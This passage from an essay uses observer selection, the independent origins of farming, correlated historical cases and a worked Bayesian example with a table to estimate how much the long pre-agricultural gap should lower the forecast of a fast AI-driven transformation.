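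Yudkowsky raised a similar possibility about the origin of life, that other self-copying molecules might have formed before the one that led to us and died out without leaving a trace. He thought this unlikely, because if such molecules formed easily, life should be common in the universe, and nobody has seen any sign of it beyond Earth. His argument uses evidence from beyond Earth, which is needed to correct for this kind of selection.

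Selection can also distort the length of the gap before farming. Suppose every intelligent species has *W* years in which to start farming before it dies out, and that farming is equally likely to begin in any year. If the average wait without a deadline would be τ years, the average wait among species that succeed is

τ − *W*/(e^(*W*/τ) − 1)

Let *W* be a million years. If τ is 10 million years, the successful species wait about 492,000 years on average. If τ is 100 million, they wait about 499,000. Farming is ten times harder to start in the second case, but a successful species could hardly tell from its own history which case it was in.

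The separate beginnings of farming are better evidence. Intelligent observers needed farming to begin only once, but it began independently at least seven times within several thousand years. Observer selection doesn't explain the extra beginnings, so farming was probably quite likely once conditions allowed it.

Hanson's three speed-ups in growth may look like a larger sample than one species. But farming supplied the people and knowledge that made industry possible, so they are stages of a single history. If *n* cases have a correlation of ρ with one another, they tell us as much about the average for their class as this many independent cases:

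*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, three cases count as one and a half.

Dependence between cases can also improve a forecast. A student's earlier essays help predict the next one because the same habits affect them all. Hanson's series could be useful in the same way if whatever sped up growth in the past will also drive growth from AI. If AI works differently, we may learn little more from three closely related cases than from one.

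### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence, can show how much the long gap before farming should count against a fast transformation by AI. The numbers here are only illustrative.

A forecaster might start with a one-in-three chance that AI will transform the world quickly. How much the long gap between the first humans and their transformation of the world should lower that chance depends on what caused the gap. If the same cause would also delay AI, a gap that long might be only a quarter as likely in a world where AI will be fast as in one where it will be slow, which would lower the chance to one in nine. If the cause affected only early humans, the gap is equally likely in both worlds, and the chance stays at one in three.

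Let *c* be the chance that the cause carries over to AI, and let *r* be the relative likelihood of one quarter. The forecaster multiplies the odds of a fast transformation by

1 − *c*(1 − *r*)

If *c* is 25%, the multiplier is about 0.81. The odds fall from 1:2 to about 0.81:2, which is a probability of 29%. If *c* is 75%, the probability falls to 18%. The last column of the table shows the result if the gap were so long that *r* fell to one hundredth.

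| Chance that the cause carries over | Forecast if *r* is 1/4 | Forecast if *r* is 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 25% | 29% | 27% |
| 50% | 24% | 20% |
| 75% | 18% | 11% |
| 100% | 11% | 0.5% |

The cause of the delay therefore matters more than its length, unless the forecaster is nearly sure that the cause applies to AI. If *c* is 25%, even an endless gap could not lower the forecast below 27%. The unstable ice-age climate probably explains much of the real gap and wouldn't delay AI, which favours a low value of *c*. Putting more weight on the difficulty of agreeing on new rules would justify a higher one.

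Other parts of the human record can raise the forecast. New Zealand's first settlers had a rapid effect, and if that is one and a half times as likely in a world where AI will be fast as in one where it won't, the forecast would rise from 29% to 38%. This assumes that the settlers and the gap provide independent evidence.

The starting probability affects the forecast more than either case does. With *c* at 25% and *r* at one quarter, the gap before farming lowers a starting probability of 10% to about 8%, and one of 67% to about 62%. The difference between the two forecasts shrinks only from 57 percentage points to about 54.
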